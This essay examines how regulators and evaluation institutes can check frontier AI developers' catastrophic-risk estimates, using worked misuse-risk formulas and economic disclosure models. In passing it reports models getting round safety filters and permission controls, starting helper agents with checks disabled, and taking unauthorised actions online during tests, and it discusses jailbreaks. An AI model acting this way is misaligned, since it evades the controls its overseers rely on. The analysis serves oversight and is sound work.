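# Information asymmetry and regulator expertise in checking frontier AI risk estimates

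## Frontier AI risk estimates and the bodies that review them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a few companies build them. Some of these companies publish a judgement of how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting against their operators' intentions. Public bodies increasingly have to assess these judgements. This raises the question of who outside a company can challenge its claim that the chance of catastrophe is "very low", and on what grounds.

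A risk estimate is a developer's stated probability, range or risk level for a defined severe harm from its model over a stated period. The idea comes from safety engineering, where risk combines the probability of harm to people with the severity of that harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international safety standard and applies it to frontier AI. Developers tend to fix the severity in advance because the harm is catastrophic by definition, which leaves the probability in dispute.

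On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released a model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". (A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend.) Anthropic had already raised the rating in August, in a longer report on all its models, and attributed the change to growing uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

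Anthropic's estimate, like many others, is given in words, which makes it hard to contradict. If a reviewer repeated the work and arrived at one chance in 200, the reviewer could not tell from the word "low" alone whether that result confirmed or refuted the estimate. Individuals sometimes give numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that figure from Paul Christiano, but it is Christiano's own view and not a company's estimate for a particular model.

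Some published levels that look like risk estimates actually measure a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, placed the company's Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise attacks that exploit them, all without human guidance. The likelihood of harm depends on much more than these capabilities.

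### What goes into an estimate

Five kinds of material go into an estimate like Anthropic's, and outsiders can get at some of them far more easily than others.

A threat scenario describes how the harm would come about. For misalignment, Anthropic describes a model that people rely on heavily, that has wide access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue a goal on its own while hiding what it is doing. Anyone can read this scenario, criticise it, or write a different one.

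Capability tests measure whether the model could do what the scenario requires of it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for the release in-house. Outsiders can also run tests, but their results depend on which version of the model they get. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which ordinary customers cannot get. That version lacks the safeguards against harmful requests, and Anthropic used it because refusals lower the scores below what the model can do.

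The estimate also has to account for the safeguards that reduce risk: filters that block dangerous requests, rules on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Outsiders can attack the filters and see what gets through, but they cannot see how well the company guards the weights or how consistently it keeps the filters on.

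Usage data show how the model behaves in real work. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission controls and, very rarely, starting helper agents with their permission checks turned off. The company says such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Nobody can check that figure without the logs, which Anthropic holds. The same is true of training records. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, relied on usage patterns, monitoring of the training process and experience with previous models, and nearly all of that evidence is held only by the developer.

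Expert judgement enters these estimates twice. Specialists first rate what the model can do, and they do not always agree. Anthropic asked chemistry experts to score, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 added to what they could have done without it. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The company's own staff then weigh all the evidence and choose the risk level. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who regularly reviews these documents, calls these ratings "ultimately" a "function of vibes", though he thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low.

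Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as a chain of eight claims, most of them with a likelihood given in words. It rates strong covert capabilities as "unlikely" and severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company says it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. To combine these steps, a reader must first choose a number for each phrase.

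### Regulators and evaluation institutes

A reviewer is anyone outside the developer's risk team who judges its estimate. Public reviewers are either regulators, which have legal power to demand information or impose penalties, or government evaluation institutes, which test models but usually cannot compel developers to hand anything over.

The AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. In the United States, the nearest equivalents are state agencies. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments from large developers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties. Anthropic says its internal compliance framework is meant to satisfy rules including the Californian act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose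 AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart are both evaluation institutes. The American one is housed in NIST, the US standards agency, and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the present administration's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. CAISSI also writes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its user.

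According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the American centre would be a place to have a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it".

An institute without legal powers can still influence a developer's risk estimate. On 4 August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its cyber safeguards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own five days earlier. When the company then raised its risk rating to "low", it cited disclosures of this kind, so AISI's test probably contributed to the change.

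Private evaluators also review estimates, and a few have worked inside OpenAI since November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement.

### Three depths of review

Any of these bodies can review an estimate at one of three depths, and each depth supports a different kind of objection.

The shallowest form of review is a completeness check, in which the reviewer asks whether the developer has filed everything that the law or its own policy requires. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contains a list that could serve as a template: risk assessments from before and after release, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and the company's internal procedures for managing risk. A careful official with no technical training could do much of this check. The official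 could notice that a section on biological weapons was missing but, if the section were there, could not tell whether its risk estimate was too low.

A reasoning check goes further by testing whether the evidence, taken as the developer presents it, supports the conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic. In one review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the company's conclusion that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. In another, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the company that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less sure of its verdict if the model had not already been in public use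 for weeks without a major incident.

A reasoning check usually ends in a finding that the developer has not shown what it set out to show. A regulator could act on that finding, but it leaves the true level of risk open, because an estimate with a poor argument behind it may still be right. A reasoning check also does not protect a reviewer against evidence that is wrong or incomplete. Reviewers can do both completeness checks and reasoning checks as document review, using only the developer's written material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked this way for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying solely on the company's internal version of the August report.

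Re-estimation means producing a separate estimate from the reviewer's own model, tests or data. A reviewer can re-estimate the whole figure or only one input. METR did the second in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. To decide whether Mythos 5.1 crossed its threshold for automated research, Anthropic had asked whether AI was causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress, and had answered no. METR's figure, as Mowshowitz reports it, was an acceleration of about 1.9 times, just short of a doubling, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision in November that the next model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold either. A second measurement lets Anthropic and those who disagree with it argue about the size of the acceleration and how to measure it, whereas a check of Anthropic's reasoning would have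 left them arguing about whether that reasoning was persuasive.

### Information asymmetry and its sources

Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision, here the developer, knows relevant facts that the other does not. Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024 of an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". This deficit has three separate sources, and a measure that fixes one may not affect the others.

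Missing facts are the most familiar kind of information asymmetry. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one example from the company's August risk report. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons were not running on a large body of exchanges with contractors. This bears directly on how much credit the safeguards deserve, and the public learned of it because the company chose to disclose it. Officials who ask for such facts do not always get them. After the summer's incidents, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for the logs and for answers to a list of questions, including how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside the container meant to confine it. In his follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not released the logs and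 had not fully answered most of the questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

A reviewer may also lack the means to test a model. AISI could observe Mythos 5 misbehaving because it had a version without cyber safeguards and the equipment to run it. Outsiders cannot do the same with a model that stays inside the company. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had such a model, "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than anything it sells and which it does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz tried to work out how strong Model 2 is. One of the company's capability indices put it only about a month of progress ahead, while the company's description suggested a lead of several releases. He guessed that the index was too low, but he could not test this without access to the model.

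A reviewer's lack of expertise is harder to notice than a lack of information. The tests for Mythos 5.1 include a set of virology questions with images, and Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs it. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and it may well be right. But even a reviewer with both sets of scores and the models themselves would need to know how much such results vary between set-ups before agreeing or objecting. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving information from developers needs this ability to draw conclusions from it, along with secure information handling, the authority and resources to act, and independence.

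The shortages affect some kinds of review more than others. A completeness check needs few facts and little skill. A reasoning check needs skill and enough facts to notice what the argument leaves out, but not access to the model. Re-estimation usually needs facts, skill and access to the model. A law that compels disclosure therefore helps most with the less demanding kinds of review, and a reviewer who receives every document may still be unable to produce their own estimate.

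Developers share some of reviewers' uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues point to a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model can give serious help to a novice who wants to build a known biological or chemical weapon. The company therefore treated Mythos 5.1 as if it could. A reviewer with the same logs, models and staff would face the same uncertainty and might reasonably make a different decision.

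## Where a reviewer can challenge a risk estimate

A number gives a reviewer something to take apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer reports the annual risk of someone using its model to cause a biological disaster as

R = N × q × u

N is the number of serious attempts a year to misuse the model in this way, and the developer puts it at 200. The chance that the safeguards fail against one attempt is q, which the developer puts at 0.02. Once they have failed, u is the added chance of disaster: the chance with the model's help minus the chance without it. The developer puts u at 0.001. Four attempts a year then get past the safeguards, each adds one chance in a thousand of disaster, and R is 0.004, or one in 250. (Strictly, this is the expected number of extra disasters a year, which for numbers this small is almost the same as the probability.)

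The figures are made up, but the formula resembles a published one. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at AISI, show how a developer could argue that misuse risk stays below a set level. Their model multiplies the expected number of attempts by the probability of success and the damage from a success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI. It represents safeguards as extra time that attackers need, which makes some of them give up. Only that extra time is measured directly by testing the safeguards. Specialists supply the other inputs, partly from tests of the AI's capabilities and partly from judgement. Clymer and colleagues call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

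Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles R, and doubling all three raises it to 0.032. A reviewer should therefore check most carefully the factor that could be wrong by the largest multiple.

Multiplying the averages can also give the wrong total even when each average is correct. Suppose ten of the 200 attempts come from skilled people, who beat the safeguards one time in five, and each of their successes adds a one in 100 chance of disaster. The other 190 attempts come from much less able people, so the averages over all 200 attempts are still 0.02 and 0.001, and the developer still reports 0.004. The skilled group alone contributes 10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02, five times the reported total. The developer should have averaged u over only the attempts that beat the safeguards, which come disproportionately from skilled people. A reviewer can raise this in a reasoning check,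 without access to the model.

### The number of attempts

Attackers hide their activity, so N is hard for anyone to count. The developer has usage records, including flagged conversations and banned accounts. Police and intelligence services may know of would-be attackers whom the developer never noticed, so N is the one factor a government could know more about than the company. Other outsiders have little evidence. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers often have to infer how people use models from surveys and voluntary reports, and that the statistics Anthropic and OpenAI have released are high-level and anonymised.

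The definition of an attempt matters as much as the number of attempts, N. Clymer and colleagues include only novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so a thousand idle questions about anthrax would add nothing to N. If a developer used this strict definition to count attempts but measured u on casual users, N and u would both be small but would describe different groups of people. A careful reader could catch this mismatch in the documents if the developer had written down both definitions.

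N may also depend on q. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year, but more people might try if someone published a reliable way around the safeguards. A reviewer could raise that possibility in a reasoning check, but would need the logs to replace 200 with another number.

### The chance that safeguards fail

Outsiders can test q more easily than the other two factors. They can send the model harmful requests and count how many get a useful answer. This takes only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. They may also need the developer's permission, since the developer can suspend their accounts.

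A record with no failures is stronger evidence when it covers more trials. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For small q, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So 150 trials without a failure support the developer's claim that q is no more than 0.02, but a claim of 0.002 would need about 1,500. Drug regulators require the same calculation for a side effect that did not appear in a medicine's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

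Refuting a badly wrong q takes far less work than confirming a very low one. If the true rate were 0.1, a reviewer who ran only 30 trials would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. A single failure in the developer's 150 trials would raise the upper bound from 0.02 to about 0.03.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble real attacks. A tester who rewords one trick 150 times has run something closer to one trial than to 150. Real attackers also learn from failure, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that adaptive attacks need not fit the usual assumption of independent tries with a fixed chance of success. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block.)

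Even if the tries are independent, the developer may have measured the success rate for the wrong unit. Suppose 0.02 is the chance that a single prompt gets through, while N counts people who each keep trying for weeks. Someone who sends 50 prompts then has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If one answer is enough to give the attacker the full benefit u, R rises to about 0.13. A reader can spot this mismatch if the documents state what counted as one trial.

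Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests how much q can change. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Finding one took an expert ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The increase is real progress, but once a jailbreak is public, other people can use it without repeating the work. In the invented example, suppose a jailbreak circulated for a month before the developer blocked it, and everyone who attacked that month used it successfully. The average q over the year would be about 0.10, and R about 0.02.

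For this reason Clymer and colleagues want a red team (people paid to break the safeguards) to keep testing after release. Its members should be more skilled than the average novice attacker. The developer should pay them well for success, give them no shares in the company, and avoid tuning the safeguards to their particular attacks beyond routine fixes. A reviewer can check a developer's account against these conditions but cannot confirm from documents alone that the account is true.

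Testers can also miss failures that did happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. An AI model often grades jailbreak tests, and its errors can make the reported success rate too high or too low. If the grader missed half of the successful attacks, 150 clean results would support only q ≤ 0.04.

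Attacks on the filters also cannot reveal a gap in coverage like Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor exchanges. A reviewer would need the logs to find one. If the invented developer's safeguards were missing for just 2% of attempts, that gap alone would account for all of q.

### The added chance of disaster

Suppose the developer's testers underestimated what the model can do, and the true u is 0.005. Then R = 200 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.02, or one chance in 50 a year. If the law set a limit of 0.01, the developer's estimate would meet it even though the real risk was twice the limit.

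A risk estimate can be too low because the testers fell short at elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A reviewer could not detect this error by reading the documents. The testers did obtain the reported scores, the description of the method is accurate, the arithmetic is correct and the conclusion follows. Better testers would have got a higher score, but nobody has produced it. To find the error, a reviewer would have to run better tests, preferably on a version of the model without safeguards.

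Even those tests would not measure u itself, because nobody can let volunteers attempt a real biological attack. If there were a harmless way to do it, by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 complete attempts without a disaster to support a chance of 0.001, plus a comparison group working without the model, because u is a difference between two chances. Historical records of such rare events are also sparse or absent. Ziosi and colleagues say that estimates may then have to rest on structured questioning of experts, and that the limits of this method for frontier AI remain underexplored.

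Companies tend to describe u in words. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. "Limited" could describe a u of either 0.001 or 0.005.

Researchers can measure uplift on tasks that stand in for parts of an attack, but the results vary with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The estimated improvement was 4.16 times, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. On one long-form virology test, however, novices did no better with AI than without it. AISI found that AI multiplied the odds of a non-expert writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus by 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9), though a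 written protocol is still several steps from a disaster.

### A laboratory trial and its limits

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group, of 77 people, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 people had only the internet.

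For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols or teaching in laboratory technique. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second (the risk ratio) is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

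The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis chosen after the fact, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI therefore seems likely to help, though probably not a great deal.

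The trial is decent evidence against a fivefold gain for novices using mid-2025 models on this kind of laboratory work. It sets no such limit on u, because one more success in the AI group would have raised that group's rate by 1.3 percentage points, thirteen times the value of u in the invented example. The trial also did not test experts or cover obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants may have got less from the models than a determined attacker would, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

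Estimating u from laboratory success also requires a judgement about how much more likely a disaster becomes when more novices can do the work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a version of this question to 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both before and after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a later trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the median was 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as about a twofold increase in risk for a fivefold increase in laboratory success.

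A reviewer cannot apply that ratio directly to u, because the forecasts cover outbreaks with any human cause, including laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. The middle half of the respondents' original answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, although it narrowed after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. Subject expertise did not obviously help. The median virologist had expected 40% of the AI group to finish, and the median superforecaster 16%, though the samples were small. A developer's choice of experts could therefore change u by far more than a factor of five, so a reviewer should ask how the developer chose them and how widely their answers varied.

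The trial is even weaker evidence about later models, because its participants mostly had models of the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can now do some biological design work on their own, a kind of help the trial did not test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed, but also cites work in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

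If a developer cited the trial to support a low u for a model released in late 2026, a reviewer could object using only a reasoning check, but producing a better figure would take another trial. The existing trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to validate the quicker tests companies can run for each release. Reviewers would then have a more recent result, but some models would still come out between trials.

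No completeness check could dispute these values. The table shows what could.

| Part of the invented estimate | Evidence that would dispute it | Who holds the evidence | Depth of review needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Averages over the wrong group, or a "trial" that is smaller than an "attempt" | Anyone with the full documents | Reasoning check |
| N = 200 attempts | Flagged conversations and banned accounts; reports of would-be attackers | The developer; police and intelligence services | Reasoning check for the definition, re-estimation for the count |
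| q = 0.02, strength of safeguards | Successful attacks, with the effort each one took | The developer's red team; outsiders with black-box access and permission to attack | Re-estimation |
| q = 0.02, coverage of safeguards | Logs of when the safeguards ran and for whom | The developer | Re-estimation using the logs |
| u = 0.001, ability of the model | Better tests on a version without safeguards; laboratory trials with current models | The developer; outsiders to whom it gives that version | Re-estimation |
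| u = 0.001, step from ability to disaster | Expert judgements and the spread between them; nobody has a direct measurement | The developer's experts; any panel a reviewer convenes | Reasoning check, or re-estimation with a new panel |

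## What economic theory says about a regulator who knows less than the firm

A developer holds much of the evidence that could contradict its own risk estimate, and it usually gains if the regulator believes the risk is low. Economists have studied this combination since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, banks and listed companies in mind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two groups of models. In one, the regulator can check what the firm reports, so the firm can withhold evidence but not lie. In the other, the regulator cannot check, so the firm can report anything it likes. An AI risk report contains both checkable and uncheckable claims. A reviewer with the right access can rerun a test and compare the scores, but nobody can verify a developer's overall judgement that the risk is "low".

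### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed reports that the sender can make up without penalty. A better-informed sender (here, the firm) reports to a receiver (the regulator), who knows what the sender wants, allows for it, and then takes an action that affects them both.

For example, suppose the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest risk anyone thinks plausible, not certain disaster. The regulator chooses how strictly to act on the same scale and wants to match the true risk. The firm wants the regulator to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the regulator's action and the action that side wanted.

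Exact reports cannot work here. If the regulator believed every number, a firm with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would expect this and add the 0.1 back, so the firm would report 0.3, and so on. Broad categories can work because switching category changes the regulator's action a lot, and most firms want to change it only slightly.

Suppose there are two possible reports, "low" and "high", with the boundary at b. After "low", the regulator knows only that the risk is between 0 and b, and does best by acting on the midpoint, b/2. After "high", the best action is (1 + b)/2. A firm whose risk is exactly b must be indifferent between the two reports, since otherwise firms just to one side of the boundary would switch. That firm wants the action b − 0.1. With squared losses, it is indifferent only if b − 0.1 lies halfway between the two actions:

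b − 0.1 = ½ × [b/2 + (1 + b)/2] = ¼ + b/2

This gives b/2 = 0.35, so b = 0.7. The regulator acts on 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A firm at the boundary wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third category will not fit. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes (Dean, 2017), derives the general rule that each category must be narrower than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want, which is 0.4 here. Three categories would have widths of w, w − 0.4 and w − 0.8. These add up to 1 only if w is about 0.73, which makes the last width negative. If the gap were only 0.05, three categories would fit, with boundaries at about 0.53 and 0.87. At a gap of 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from the report.

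Even two categories cut the regulator's average squared error from about 0.083 to about 0.031. The firm gains nothing by shading its reports, because the regulator allows for the bias and its action still averages 0.5. The firm's average loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the firm could prove every figure. So a firm that did not yet know its own risk would be better off with a reviewer who could check its reports.

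For AI, this suggests that making a developer replace "low" with a number achieves little unless the developer also has to show the parts of the estimate, as in the invented estimate of misuse risk. A reviewer can then test some of those parts. In the example, "high" is also more informative than "low" because "low" covers 70% of the range. Outsiders may therefore have learned more from Anthropic's decision to raise its own rating in August than from its earlier reassurances.

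The assumption most likely to fail is that a firm faces no consequences for false reports. A developer that misreports may face penalties, leaks by its staff, or distrust of its next report, and any of these risks can make its reports more informative. The regulator also has to know how much the firm's preferences differ from its own. Nobody has measured that gap for an AI company, and it probably varies between companies.

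### Evidence that a firm can withhold but not fake

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied what he called persuasion games, such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. The firm chooses which facts to report, but whatever it reports must be true. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied the same problem for sellers.

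Suppose that every developer has run a test that reveals its risk, again between 0 and 1, and that at first only those below 0.2 publish the result. The silent developers have an average risk of 0.6, so the regulator assumes 0.6 for any developer that doesn't publish. A developer at 0.5 now does better by publishing. Once everyone below 0.6 has published, the average among the silent developers rises to 0.8, and more of them come forward. The process stops only when the regulator assumes the worst possible result from any silent developer, because then no developer gains by staying silent.

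The same reasoning applies to vague statements. The firm in Milgrom's model may report a range instead of a figure, and a fully sceptical regulator assumes the worst value in that range. If "limited" uplift could mean an added chance of disaster of either 0.001 or 0.005, the regulator should use 0.005 until the developer proves otherwise.

Milgrom's result makes a completeness check more powerful than it looks, because an official who cannot interpret a virology score can still assume a missing one is bad. But the result requires that the regulator can detect any withholding and communication costs nothing.

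Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that would not harm the business if it came out. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the mathematics for share prices, and it carries over to risk. Let z be the chance that a developer has no test result and cannot prove that it has none. Developers with results publish if their risk is below some threshold T and otherwise stay silent. The regulator's best guess after silence then averages two groups: those with no result, whose average risk is 0.5, and those hiding a result above T, whose average is (1 + T)/2. A developer exactly at T must do equally well either way, so T equals that guess:

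T = [z × ½ + (1 − z)(1 − T) × (1 + T)/2] ÷ [z + (1 − z)(1 − T)]

The solution is T = 1/(1 + √z), where z is the share of developers with no test result and T is the risk above which the others hide theirs. If a quarter of developers have no result, T is 2/3, and a third of the developers with results hide them. The regulator then treats a developer whose test showed a risk of 0.95 the same as one whose test showed 0.67. Even if only one developer in a hundred has no result, the 9% of the others with the highest risk can still hide theirs.

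This is a realistic worry for AI, because companies invent many of their own tests and run them on models that outsiders have never seen. Besides helping a reviewer interpret results, expertise makes the reviewer harder to convince that no result exists, because they know which tests any competent team would have run. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) reports a similar result for shares, where firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A regulator could get much of the same benefit by naming the tests it expects, or by making developers register each test before they run it.

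Publishing a result can also harm a developer directly, because it might help an attacker or a competitor. If this harm is as bad for the developer as a 0.1 increase in its perceived risk, developers whose risk is above 0.8 stay silent, and the regulator correctly estimates their average risk at 0.9. Reporting confidentially to the regulator would remove most of this reason for staying silent.

In practice, firms are more forthcoming than these models predict. Smith cites research finding that the models cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news, and suggests that managers may do so because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued. Anthropic's disclosure that its biological filters had been off for eleven months looks like an example of a firm revealing more than the models predict.

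### Fines and the chance of getting caught

A regulator that cannot rely on voluntary disclosure can punish false statements. Suppose a developer would gain G by understating its risk. The regulator inspects with probability p, an inspection detects the misstatement with probability d, and the penalty is F. A developer that cares only about expected money will report honestly if

p × d × F ≥ G

The reviewer's expertise enters through d. Suppose that understating the risk lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $100 million.

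| Inspection rate (p) | Chance of detection (d) | Fine (F) | Expected fine | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | $1 billion | $25 million | No |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | $2 billion | $50 million | No |
| 1 | 0.05 | $1 billion | $50 million | No |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $1 billion | $100 million | Just |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | $250 million | $112.5 million | Yes |

When d is 0.05, a billion-dollar fine has an expected cost of only a quarter of the gain, and inspecting every developer raises that only to half. At the original inspection rate, the fine would have to reach $4 billion to match the gain. Legislatures usually cap fines well below what the formula requires, and p cannot exceed 1, so a regulator with a low d may be able to deter only by raising d.

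The chance of detection also depends on what the developer misstates. A reviewer is almost certain to notice a missing chapter, but a reviewer who has only documents may have almost no chance of detecting that a test score is too low because the testers deliberately held back. A developer inclined to cheat would therefore choose to understate the test score.

Making more accusations does not solve the problem, because deterrence depends on how well the reviewer can tell a false estimate from an honest one. If inspectors also wrongly penalise honest developers, with probability w, honesty no longer fully avoids the fine and the condition becomes p × (d − w) × F ≥ G. In the fourth row of the table, a w of 0.1 would halve the deterrent to $50 million.

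Money may also be the wrong measure. A company that believes it is in a race for a decisive lead might value G far above any fine, while one that depends on public trust might fear exposure more than the penalty. If the fine comes only after a catastrophe, the company may already be bankrupt.

What a regulator learns also depends on how the reporting duty is designed. Franke and Simons (2023) added uncertain enforcement to a model like Dye's, with a rule that requires only firms below a set value to disclose. The worst firms disclose because they must, the best disclose because it makes them look good, and those in the middle don't disclose. A law that required developers to report only risks above a threshold could likewise leave risks just below it undisclosed.

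### Arguments a regulator cannot follow

A regulator can receive all the evidence and still give way because it cannot answer the firm's argument. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models this for banks. In its worked example, half the banks are good and half are bad, and the regulator wants tighter rules only for the bad ones. A bank looks for an argument against tighter rules by drawing balls from an urn, where green balls support its case and red balls count against it. Green balls make up 80% of a good bank's urn and 20% of a bad bank's. Each draw costs money, and the bank shows the regulator only one ball. Each ball also has a level of complexity, and people who are not sophisticated enough to understand it cannot see the ball's colour.

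A sophisticated bank can find arguments easily, so a simple argument from such a bank proves little, and expert regulators insist on complex ones. Less able regulators who want to pass for experts have to do the same. Rejecting an argument without refuting it would reveal that they did not understand it and lower their future salary, so they accept it. Bad banks exploit this by presenting flawed arguments that are too complex for these regulators to understand.

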